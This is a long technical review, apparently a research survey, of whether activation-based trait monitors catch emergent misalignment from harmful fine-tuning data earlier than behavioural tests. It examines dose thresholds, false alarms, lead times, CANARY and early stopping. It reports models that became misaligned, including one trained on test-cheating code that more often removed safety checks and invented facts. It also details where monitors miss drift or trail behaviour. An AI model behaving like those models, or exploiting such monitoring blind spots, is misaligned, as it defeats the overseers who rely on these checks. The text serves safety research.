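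The monitors missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones (0.9%). Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had measured rates of misaligned answers between 6.06% and 8.33%. With roughly 70 scorable answers per checkpoint, each would have been classified as safe with one or two fewer misaligned answers, so these misses are not alarming.

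The regressor mattered here too. Ridge regression flagged every one of Mistral's 45 safe checkpoints.

This control is the strongest evidence that the monitor can separate harmful drift from harmless drift. Its main weakness is that the benign runs ended with less drift than the harmful runs in every model, so a limit on total distance, set separately for each model, might also have separated the finished models. The comparison doesn't include a distance-only monitor, or harmless training that moves a model as far as harmful training does. The closest case is the pair of Llama runs described earlier, which ended at the same point on the dominant axis with very different misalignment rates, but that is only one pair.

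### Correct medical advice also moves the readings

Kaplan took trait readings with the same published code and came to a more cautious conclusion, calling the readings "sensitive but not specific". Training Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 correct medical answers moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the later addition of harmful content did. The model's behaviour on the matching questions did not get worse after the medical training. With reasoning off, it declined unnecessary resources or influence in 82.8% of its answers before that training and 87.8% after it.

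Benign drift makes up a similar share of the total here and in the extreme-sports result, although the two results seem to conflict at first. The correct advice accounts for about twice as much shift as the harmful content adds, so benign drift is about two-thirds of the total, compared with 65% for Qwen in the sports control. The match is partly luck, since one figure describes a single trait in a newer Qwen model and the other combines seven traits. Still, both studies found that most of the shift in a harmful Qwen run would have happened with harmless answers too.

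The two studies handled that movement differently. Kaplan looked at individual readings, and a raw power-seeking reading doesn't show how much of it is harmless. Nghiem and colleagues combined all seven readings in a regressor that had learned from the calibration runs which combinations went with bad behaviour.

An invented example with two traits shows why the combination helps. Suppose harmless training lowers a model's honesty reading by 0.1 and raises its confidence reading by 0.3, while harmful training lowers honesty by 0.3 and raises confidence by 0.1. Both drifts have a length of √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, so size can't distinguish them. An alarm based on confidence alone would flag the harmless model first. A rule that flags any fall in honesty of more than 0.2 classifies both models correctly, but finding that rule requires earlier runs with known outcomes.

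Kaplan did not apply the fitted alarm to the model trained on correct advice, so it is unclear whether the alarm would have gone off. It might have, because Kaplan used six times as many examples as a typical run by Nghiem and colleagues, and harmless drift can build up in longer runs. When Nghiem's group trained their four models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, none crossed the 6% limit, but an alarm based on the dominant axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Monitors that used all seven readings also gave many false alarms in some of the models.

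### What a matched benign run can and can't correct

Kaplan subtracts the readings of a matched benign run, which leaves the effect of the harmful answers. On Qwen, this effect grew steadily as the harmful answers' share of the training data rose. The method works well for experiments and needs no regressor, but it is harder to use as an everyday monitor. Kaplan advises organisations to fine-tune twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, which only works if someone already suspects a particular part. The seven-trait monitor compares each checkpoint with the original model, so once calibrated it needs no second run.

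One benign run may also be a shaky baseline. Kaplan repeated some fine-tunes with the same data and a different random seed. The resulting readings differed by up to about 20% of the full shift from entirely harmful data, with the largest gaps in corrigibility and confidence. For harmlessness the gap was only 2%. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by just 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow. A small difference between one harmful run and one benign run could easily come from the seed. (These estimates rest on only three pairs of runs, so they are rough themselves.)

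A more basic problem is that training on harmless data can also make a model less safe, and subtracting the benign run's result hides this. Training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, by 31 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and based them on only 35 requests, but they fit earlier findings that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If refusals fall by the same amount in a harmful run and its matched benign run, subtracting one from the other shows no loss.

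Anyone deciding whether to release a model should therefore compare it with the original as well as with the matched benign run. The benign run helps identify the effect of the harmful answers, but the model's overall movement has to be measured from the original. Some of the movement Kaplan saw after training on correct advice may reflect the weaker refusals. If so, the readings detected a real change in disposition, though not the one they are named for.

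### Are these test cases unusually easy?

Most of the harmful datasets in both studies are narrow, with every answer on the same kind of subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found that such training leaves unusually obvious marks on a model. Six of the 33 were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, which are among the subjects that Nghiem and colleagues used.

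The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then found the words most closely associated with this difference. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the web text was unrelated to finance. When they steered the model with this difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

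An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. Without them, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. In three small models trained on false facts, they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the direction of the difference with the original model's activations. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data, as expected if the constant trace had been lowering it.

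This could explain part of Kaplan's result. Correct and harmful medical answers share a subject, so training on either would leave a constant medical trace. If that trace lies partly along the power-seeking direction, the reading would rise even if the model's behavior didn't change. This is speculative, and checking it would require measuring the overlap between the trace and the power-seeking direction.

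Ordinary fine-tuning data is often more varied. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and weaker traces after training on a wider subject area. Adding one sample of general text for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced the traces considerably. With one for every fine-tuning sample, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. These mixing experiments used the models trained on false facts, so they don't show directly how mixing would affect emergent misalignment. But the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for broader training.

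More varied data could give a trait monitor fewer false alarms, since harmless drift might shrink if the examples no longer share a subject. But a few harmful examples scattered through a large mixed dataset might also leave a fainter signal, which a monitor calibrated on narrow runs could miss. Mixing may weaken trait readings less than it weakens the traces, because the readings come from the last token of a chat prompt, while the traces tend to be clearest in the first few tokens of a text. Even so, a miss rate of 1.8% is probably closer to the best case than to what a company should expect from its own mixed data.

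## Do internal features move at doses of harmful data that behavioural tests miss?

Harmful examples in a real training set are usually mixed with many good ones, so it matters how small a share activation-based and behavioural tests can each detect. Several teams have measured this by comparing finished models trained on different doses of harmful data. If an activation-based reading changes at a dose where behaviour seems unchanged, either the reading is more sensitive or the behavioural test was poor.

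### OpenAI's mixtures

Wang and colleagues built two series of mixtures, each with 6,000 examples. One combined secure and insecure code, and the other correct and subtly incorrect health advice. They fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture, scored it on their 44 standard questions, and measured how much the toxic persona feature had risen.

Mild misalignment appeared at a dose of 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In both series, the feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%, and the feature kept rising with the dose. The satire features were less useful for spotting incorrect data, so the result depends on monitoring the right feature.

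A similar gap appeared when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that passed automated tests dishonestly, for example by editing or skipping the tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

Other behavioural tests also found the problem, so the feature was picking up something real. Compared with the honest version, the cheating model more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its goal, and it made up more facts about events after its training data ended. The feature did better than the 44 questions at detecting the problem, but no better than a wider set of tests.

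Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code by training it further on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. The model was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code, so the feature may have been tracking damage that the misalignment score no longer reflected.

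A model can also score badly on behavioural tests when the internal feature shows little activity. After training on some human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave answers that the judge marked as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. Those models were also fairly incoherent, and their bad answers were less malicious. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

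### Is there a fixed dose at which behaviour changes?

The behavioural thresholds of 25% and 75% are not constants of GPT-4o. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 examples in four subjects: code, finance, health and law. They varied the incorrect share from 10% to 90% and trained three models for each mixture. On standard misalignment questions, they found noticeable effects in finance, health and law only above 75% incorrect data. For code, they found none at any dose. (Their account of low doses is inconsistent. They describe the effects of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold rise in dangerous outputs in another.)

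For health advice, two teams used the same base model and the same amount of data, but one found a threshold of 25% and the other a threshold above 75%. They used different training settings, datasets and scoring rules, any of which could explain the difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a reported misalignment rate depends on the dataset, model, training setup, judge and the judge's cut-offs. It also shows that fine-tuned models with the same rate on eight widely used questions can misbehave in different ways.

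The choice of questions probably matters most. Wang and colleagues also tested their code mixtures with a broader set of 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour. As the dose rose, the test for vulnerable code was the first to exceed its baseline. This is plausible, since a model trained on some insecure code should start writing insecure code before it misbehaves in unrelated ways, such as praising dictators. An auditor who knows what the training data is about can therefore get an earlier behavioural signal by testing the model on that subject.

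Cues from the training data can make behavioural tests even more sensitive. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, its misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4% even at 90% insecure code. With the Python-string system prompt, models showed misalignment at only 5% insecure code, the same dose at which OpenAI's feature rose.

However, the two results at 5% are not directly comparable. In Dubiński's mixtures, only the harmful examples involved code, so a prompt that looked like code could act as a trigger. In OpenAI's code mixtures, the harmless examples also involved code, so the same prompt might have been a weaker trigger.

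The more serious problem is that a tester has to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Few people would think to test a fishing prompt without having seen the data. If an internal reading also moved on ordinary prompts, it would be valuable here because nobody would need to guess the cue.

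### CANARY and the 1% claim

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reports detection at a much lower dose. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts from the training subject through a model before and after fine-tuning, and subtracts the original activations at the last token from the new ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model then rebuilds this difference, leaving out features that mostly carry style and formatting. The score for a prompt x is the squared length of what remains:

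S(x) = ‖F(h_new(x) − h_old(x))‖²

Here h is the activation and F is the filter. The score measures how far the activations moved in any direction that the filter lets through. Unlike a trait reading, it has no harmful direction built in.

In the abstract of *CANARY* on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Parekh claims perfect detection at a 1% dose "across four model architectures" and says that harm first appears in generated text at a dose above 7.5%. The experiments in the full paper are narrower. The 1% result comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards. Parekh tested the other three at doses of 5% or 10%. Three of the four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82.

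The behavioural test in the comparison is weak. Parekh generated text with a method that exaggerates the difference between the two models, scored 30 prompts, and counted harm as detectable if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, which means at least two of the 30. A model with a true harm rate of 5% would give fewer than two harmful answers about 55% of the time, so the test could easily miss it. At a dose of 7.5%, the harm rate was 13.3%, or four answers out of 30.

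The output test may also have missed harm that other prompts could reveal. In a later experiment, Parekh suppressed 16 autoencoder features in the Qwen model and reports that its harm rate fell from 70% to 10%. The paper gives the dose for this model as 5%. If that's correct, a model that counted as clean on the output test gave harmful answers 70% of the time in the later experiment, before Parekh suppressed the features.

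It is also puzzling that the internal signal barely grew with the dose of harmful data. Parekh measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, which was 3.28 at a dose of 1% and 3.67 at 20%. A score that tracked the amount of harmful training should have grown much more. Even a few harmful examples may saturate the effect, or the score may respond to some other difference between the contaminated runs and the clean ones.

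Parekh's own formula for the detection limit makes this harder to explain, because it assumes the average score shifts in proportion to the dose. For Qwen, the paper gives a shift of about 25 per unit of dose and a spread of 0.59. At a dose of 0.01, the shift should therefore be 0.25, less than half the spread. That implies an AUROC of about 0.62, but the measured value was 1.000. Either the formula is wrong at low doses or something other than the dose produced most of the signal.

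Parekh included two controls. Training Qwen on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens left the score at chance level, which is decent evidence that the method doesn't respond to every change. But the false-positive rate for clean models, below 2.5%, follows from setting the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the clean average. Training many new clean models and counting how often the alarm went off would be more convincing.

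The method also worked less well with small LoRA updates. When Parekh restricted fine-tuning to rank 4, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Customers who fine-tune a model cheaply may well use LoRA, so the 1% result is weak evidence of what the method would catch in their models.

### Distance without a direction

An exploratory replication on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B found a similar gap with a simpler measure. It measured the cosine distance at layer 12 between the activations of models trained on different doses of bad medical advice and those of a model trained only on good advice. At a dose of 5%, the distance was already 28% of its value at a dose of 100%, and at 10% it was 45%. A judge flagged a meaningful share of the models' answers to open-ended questions only at a dose of 100%.

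An AI agent searched for prompts that brought out misaligned answers at lower doses, and the prompts it found lowered the behavioural threshold to a dose of 50%. The most effective ones tended to offer fixed choices, raise the stakes or give the model an excuse to relax its standards. The original questions had therefore caused part of the gap between the internal and behavioural thresholds, but a gap remained with the new prompts.

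Distance reflects every kind of change, including change caused by the subject of the training data. Comparing with a model trained on good medical advice removes much of the subject's effect, but the distance still reflects any remaining differences between the two sets of answers, such as topic emphasis, tone or length.

A distance also can't be negative. Two models trained on the same good advice with different random seeds would still be some distance apart, which could account for part of the 28%. Trait readings have an advantage because random changes can push them up or down, so these changes should partly cancel when researchers average over several runs.

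### Kaplan's dose series

Kaplan ran the most informative dose experiment, because it used both trait readings and a behavioural test of known precision on the same models. Kaplan trained every Qwen3.5-9B model with LoRA on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of harmful answers. Each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. The models were compared with the matched benign run.

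The behavioural test covered self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Kaplan collected two answers to every paraphrase of the 30 questions. A separate test counted each model's harmful answers to 240 medical questions from outside the training set. In the table, drift is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers relative to the model trained on correct advice.

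| Dose | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 | 8% |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 | 25% |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 | 42% |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | 54% |

With reasoning on, the reading appears far more sensitive than behaviour. At a dose of 75%, the reading has made 71% of its full shift, but the answers still match the comparison model's. Behaviour does not clearly change until the dose reaches 90%.

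With reasoning off, most of that advantage disappears. At doses of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the rate of harmful medical answers reaches 15%, 46%, 78% and 94% of its final value, and the power-seeking reading follows a very similar path. Self-interest lags a little at the lower doses but catches up by the 75% dose.

At a 25% dose of harmful data, the medical questions were arguably a better detector than the internal readings. About 19 of the 240 answers were harmful, compared with none from the model trained on correct advice. The power-seeking reading moved by 20% of its full shift, but two runs on identical data with different seeds differed by 16%. The self-interest result was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Harmlessness was the clearest of the readings, at 54% of its full shift.

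Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase, and Kaplan found that its readings and behaviour moved together. At a dose of 75%, its power-seeking reading was somewhat further along, with 94% of its full shift complete, while its self-interest drift was 19 points, compared with 31 at full dose. But Kaplan trained no Llama models at doses between 0% and 75%, so we can't tell from this experiment which would have moved first.

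Kaplan's low-dose results are hard to reconcile with CANARY. At 7.5% harmful data, the readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility were all within 1% of zero, and confidence had moved by 6% in the wrong direction. Only harmlessness had moved noticeably, by 23%. Kaplan treats the harmlessness percentages as the noisiest because harmlessness has the smallest full shift, although this reading varied little between seeds. With only one training run at this dose, it's hard to tell whether the movement was an early signal or chance.

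The two studies could both be right, because they measure different things. CANARY measures movement in many directions using prompts from the training subject, while Kaplan tracks fixed traits on general prompts. A few harmful medical examples could change how a model processes medical questions without shifting its general disposition. The models also differ in size by a factor of 18, and Kaplan used LoRA, which weakened CANARY's signal at rank 4. Running both methods on the same low-dose models would help explain why the results differ.

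### How does reasoning hide the drift?

The result at 75% with reasoning on is unlikely to be a simple failure to collect enough answers. Kaplan calculated that the drift was probably no larger than about 3 percentage points, or 4.3 in a repeat with a different seed. (Some of the comparisons with reasoning on used different servers, which could add differences of up to about 3 points.)

A small amount of reasoning hid much of the drift. When Kaplan let the model reason for up to 256 tokens, self-interest drift at the 75% dose fell from 21 points to 5. At the 100% dose it fell from 40 points to 20, and allowing more than 1,024 tokens did not reduce it further.

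Kaplan's results give little support to the idea that the model reasons its way to a harmful conclusion and then conceals it with an acceptable answer. Kaplan classified the end of the reasoning behind each self-interest answer. At the 75% dose, only 6 of 349 cases combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, and the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers. The check was rough, since the classifier had been validated on answers rather than reasoning.

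The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed direct answers more than answers given after reasoning. To test whether a reasoning phase mattered regardless of its content, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. The drift at 75% fell from 23 points to about 15 with this filler, and to 5 with real reasoning. The effect of filler was uncertain, but the content of the reasoning clearly reduced drift more.

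Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answers again. A ceiling effect explains a smaller part of the result. Reasoning raised the share of aligned answers even in the comparison model, from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences to show, though this alone couldn't hide a drift of 30 points.

If a company always runs its model with reasoning on, the model's answers may predict what users will see better than the activation readings do. But operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money, and the hidden drift can then appear in the answers.

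### How much can a score of 0% hide?

Misalignment rates in open models are often below 1%, where small tests have very little power. Kaplan gives the example of a rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed from each model is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, n is about 4,000.

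In practice, more answers are usually needed, because answers to similar questions are not independent. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000 answers. Asking the same few questions thousands of times gives a precise rate for those questions but little evidence of how the model would answer others.

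The gap OpenAI found between internal changes and behavioural scores might come from too narrow a range of questions, but probably not from too few answers. In one of its repair experiments, a remaining score of 0.1% came from a single ambiguous case, which suggests roughly 1,000 answers per model. If the dose experiment used a similar number, a score of 0% would make a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely on those 44 questions. CANARY's 30-prompt test has too few answers and too narrow a range of questions.

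The studies also use different standards for features and behaviour. A feature counts as having moved when its average activation rises, whereas behaviour often counts as having changed only when a judge sees clearly malicious answers. A feature can rise slightly in every model while the misalignment score stays at zero, because no answer is malicious enough for the judge to count. Even if both measures track the same underlying change, the feature will tend to move at a lower dose.

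A fairer comparison would be to train several benign models on each dataset, set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate on those models, and then find the lowest dose that each alarm reliably catches. The behavioural test would include questions on the training subject and, for reasoning models, answers given without reasoning. The benign models need different seeds because if a reading rises at a 5% dose by less than it varies between repeat runs, the rise could easily be noise.

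## During a training run, do the readings move before behaviour does?

In the most direct test so far, an activation alarm usually went off at the same checkpoint where behaviour crossed its limit. The dose experiments can't show whether readings move first during a run, because they compare finished models. The largest possible lead within a run depends on how drift unfolds. If a model's character changes within a few steps, even an excellent reading can change only shortly before behaviour does.

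### Is drift abrupt or gradual?

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for abrupt drift. It used rank-1 LoRA additions, in which the matrices B and A are a single column and a single row. Everything such an addition writes into the model therefore lies along one direction, which makes its movement easy to follow. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the model learned the misalignment direction within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition showed in both the trained weights and the misalignment results.

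Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how Turner's group looked for the transition. They took the LoRA vector v at step t and compared it with its position five steps earlier and five steps later:

r(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and r is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a spike in r marks a sudden turn.

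In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Arnold and Lörch studied the transition by measuring how the distribution of a model's outputs changes during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in that study, and that it worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If that holds generally, a monitor that responds to any change would go off well before misalignment, but mostly because the model had started to write differently.

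Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the sharp transition and mostly failed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and measured the turning of the LoRA vectors throughout. In the rank-1 run, r jumped at about step 200 of the first phase, but the jump did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate. In the later phases, r rose and fell repeatedly without a similar jump. The only clear peak in gradient size was near step 200, and they considered it spurious.

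This failed replication on one model weakens the case for a reliable internal signature but doesn't rule one out. The timing comparison is also flawed, because the jump comes from the rank-1 run, while the misalignment curve that the paper compares it with is labelled as a rank-32 run. There is no reason to expect the two to change at the same step.

Rao and colleagues found that a sudden recovery in behaviour depended largely on answer length. After the first risky phase, about 40 examples of safe advice, or five training steps, sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and a second risky phase hardly raised it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could be misaligned a second time. A matched benign run should therefore use answers of similar length, because a trait reading might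 respond to length too.

The scoring can also make drift look sharper than it is. If a model's typical alignment score fell steadily from 60 to 20, its misalignment rate would stay near zero for most of the run and then climb quickly as the scores dropped below 30. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score.

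How fast a model drifts depends heavily on the training method. In experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, drift along the dominant axis built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it levelled off within 10 steps, by the first checkpoint. Behaviour also changed faster with full fine-tuning. The study's error counts imply that nearly every checkpoint from full fine-tuning on harmful advice was already past the 6% limit.

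Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, seems to allow slower change. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, it became more misaligned as training progressed. The later checkpoints were also less coherent, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Ordinary LoRA runs therefore seem gradual enough to allow a warning, although when change is slow, each reading provides less evidence of it.

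### The measured lead times

Nghiem and colleagues defined lead time as how many steps earlier their monitor's predicted misalignment rate first passed 6% than the measured rate did. All 24 held-out runs, three per model on each of two datasets (risky financial advice and subtle misinformation), crossed that threshold.

The alarm came before the behavioural crossing in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. On risky financial advice, the mean lead was 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen and zero for Mistral and Gemma. These averages and the error counts for each model and dataset imply the following leads in the individual runs.

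| Model | Risky financial advice | Subtle misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 steps early in all three runs | Same checkpoint in all three |
| Mistral 7B | Same checkpoint in all three | Same checkpoint in all three |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | One 20 steps early, one at the same checkpoint, one 10 steps late | Same checkpoint in all three |
| Gemma 2 9B | Same checkpoint in all three | 10 steps late in all three |

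This looks more like calibration error than evidence that activations move before behaviour. If they generally did, most models should show at least a small lead. Instead, the readings were consistently early for Llama on financial advice and consistently late for Gemma on misinformation. The simplest explanation is that the regressor predicted slightly too high a rate in the first case and slightly too low a rate in the second.

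The three runs in each cell tend to agree, so the 24 runs are closer to eight independent cases. The leads total only 10 steps across all 24 runs, so moving one alarm by one checkpoint could double the average lead or reduce it to zero.

All five of the monitor's false positives were early alarms. Three came one checkpoint before the crossing, one in each of the three Llama runs, and the other two came from a single Qwen run. All four runs later became dangerous, so an engineer would probably find these alarms useful.

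A lower alarm threshold would produce earlier alarms, but also more false ones. A lead time is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

A median lead of zero is roughly what one should expect from a regressor trained to predict the current misalignment rate. Some of the seven trait readings may still start to move before behaviour does. Fitting a regressor to the misalignment rate two checkpoints ahead could test this without new training runs. If it predicted the future rate better than the current behavioural score did, the activations would contain some advance information.

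### How short a lead could this test detect?

Checkpoints are ten steps apart, which makes a tie hard to interpret. Suppose the monitor would have gone off at step 31 and behaviour crossed its limit at step 39. Both changes first show up at step 40, so the recorded lead is zero instead of eight steps. In each of the 16 ties, the monitor could have led or trailed behaviour by any amount under ten steps.

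The 24 dangerous runs contain 95 safe checkpoints, or about four each, so a single ten-step interval covers roughly a quarter of the time before the crossing.

The crossing itself is blurred because the behavioural test is small. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6% and all 72 of its answers can be scored, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 72) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. That is nearly half of the limit the test is supposed to detect.

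A checkpoint with 72 scorable answers counts as dangerous if at least five are misaligned. A model with a true misalignment rate of 3% would reach five about 6.5% of the time. Over four such checkpoints, the chance of at least one accidental crossing is about 24%. This would date the change in behaviour too early and could hide the fact that the readings moved first, if they did.

The opposite error can make the readings appear to move before behaviour when they don't. A model with a true misalignment rate of 10% would give four or fewer misaligned answers about 14% of the time, and the test would classify it as safe.

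This might explain the three early alarms in Llama. If the true rate was already 10% when the alarm went off, the chance that all three runs would still appear safe is only about 0.3%. If the rate had just reached 6%, the chance is about 18%. So the monitor may have detected a rate close to the limit, and the 72 answers happened to miss it. These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is only roughly true.

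A better test would save a checkpoint every step or two around the expected crossing and collect several hundred answers at each. With 720 independent answers, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the actual error would probably be larger. For full fine-tuning, most of these checkpoints would have to come from the first ten steps.

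### A forecast from the first training step

Some information that could serve as a warning is available before training has changed the model. One experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calculated how the first training step would change the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and whether that change would favour misaligned answers. The calculation used gradients, not activations.

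The experiment scored behaviour with a margin instead of a judge. For each question, the margin is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned answer. It changes smoothly and can show a shift long before the model writes anything objectionable.

The researcher compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as teaching material. In 69% of the 75 question groups, the first step on insecure code pushed the margin further towards the misaligned answer. The strength of that push correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each group's margin later moved. The correlation reached full strength by step 20 and held until the last measurement at step 375.

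This measurement would make a poor alarm because it mostly predicts which questions are easy to shift, whatever the training data. The difference between the two kinds of training was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary harmless chat favoured the misaligned answers more than insecure code did.

The judged answers didn't distinguish the two kinds of training either. After fine-tuning, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the teaching version. An internal difference was detectable early in training, but it did not lead to the difference in behaviour that a monitor is supposed to predict.

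### Does hallucination come before malice?

Some kinds of bad behaviour appear before others, and an early one could serve as a warning that doesn't require access to activations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on medical and maths data. The data for each subject came in a normal version and two misaligned versions, one mild and one strong.

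They saved a checkpoint every two steps, which gives much finer resolution than checkpoints ten steps apart. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (invented facts and ungrounded claims) and for "evil" (attempts to harm or manipulate people). To avoid relying on a single number from GPT-4.1-mini, they averaged its 20 most likely scoring tokens, weighted by probability.

With misaligned medical data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and evil at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the evil score had reached about 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. The rise in hallucination was therefore an early warning, but it came only 12 to 14 steps before the rise in evil, which left little time to act.

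The size of the lead is uncertain. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives a lead of about 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the onset steps are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six to seven checkpoints. Perhaps the larger figure compares other points on the two curves. Even the smaller figure is longer than nearly all the leads Nghiem and colleagues measured, though the two studies use different scores and different definitions of onset.

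The misaligned medical data teaches a model to give false answers, so the early rise in hallucination may show only that the model is learning its task. On misaligned maths data, the hallucination score passed 60 while the evil score stayed below 0.75. An alarm based on hallucination would have gone off in those runs even though no malice followed.

Such an alarm could still be a useful reason to inspect the training data. It also sets a higher bar for activation monitors. If a monitor detects a problem before the standard misalignment questions do, but after a simple test for invented facts does, its lead has little practical value.

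### Is it enough to stop training early?

If a model learns its task before its disposition deteriorates, an engineer can stop training in between and may not need a warning. Schreiber and Goldstein found such a gap for insecure code. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with LoRA and compared the checkpoints with those from models trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions. A checkpoint counted as safe if its scores were not significantly worse than those of the secure-code model.

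Misalignment appeared in seven runs, each a different combination of model and random seed. By the last safe checkpoint, the models in these runs had learned 93% of the task on average. Five had learned at least 90%, and the lowest, in a Qwen3-235B run, had learned 75%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 in one run and all of it in the other, and became misaligned only afterwards.

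The task in this experiment was writing insecure code, which few companies would want their model to learn. When a dataset teaches a useful skill but includes some bad examples, the model might take longer to learn the skill than the harmful pattern. The 93% figure is therefore evidence that task learning and misalignment can happen at different times, but it can't be used to predict how often they will in ordinary fine-tuning.

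The gap nearly vanished when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none reached 90% while staying safe. This is probably because the advice is much closer than insecure code to the harmful behaviour the test measures. The early misalignment fits the early rise in evil that Park's group saw with medical data.

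The choice of behavioural test also affects the stopping point. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code analysis with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract common falsehoods as answers. Truthfulness got worse in 13 combinations of model and seed, and stopping early would have avoided this in 11 of them with almost no loss of task performance. In the other two, truthfulness fell when the models had learned 5.9% and 0% of the task, so there was no useful stopping point.

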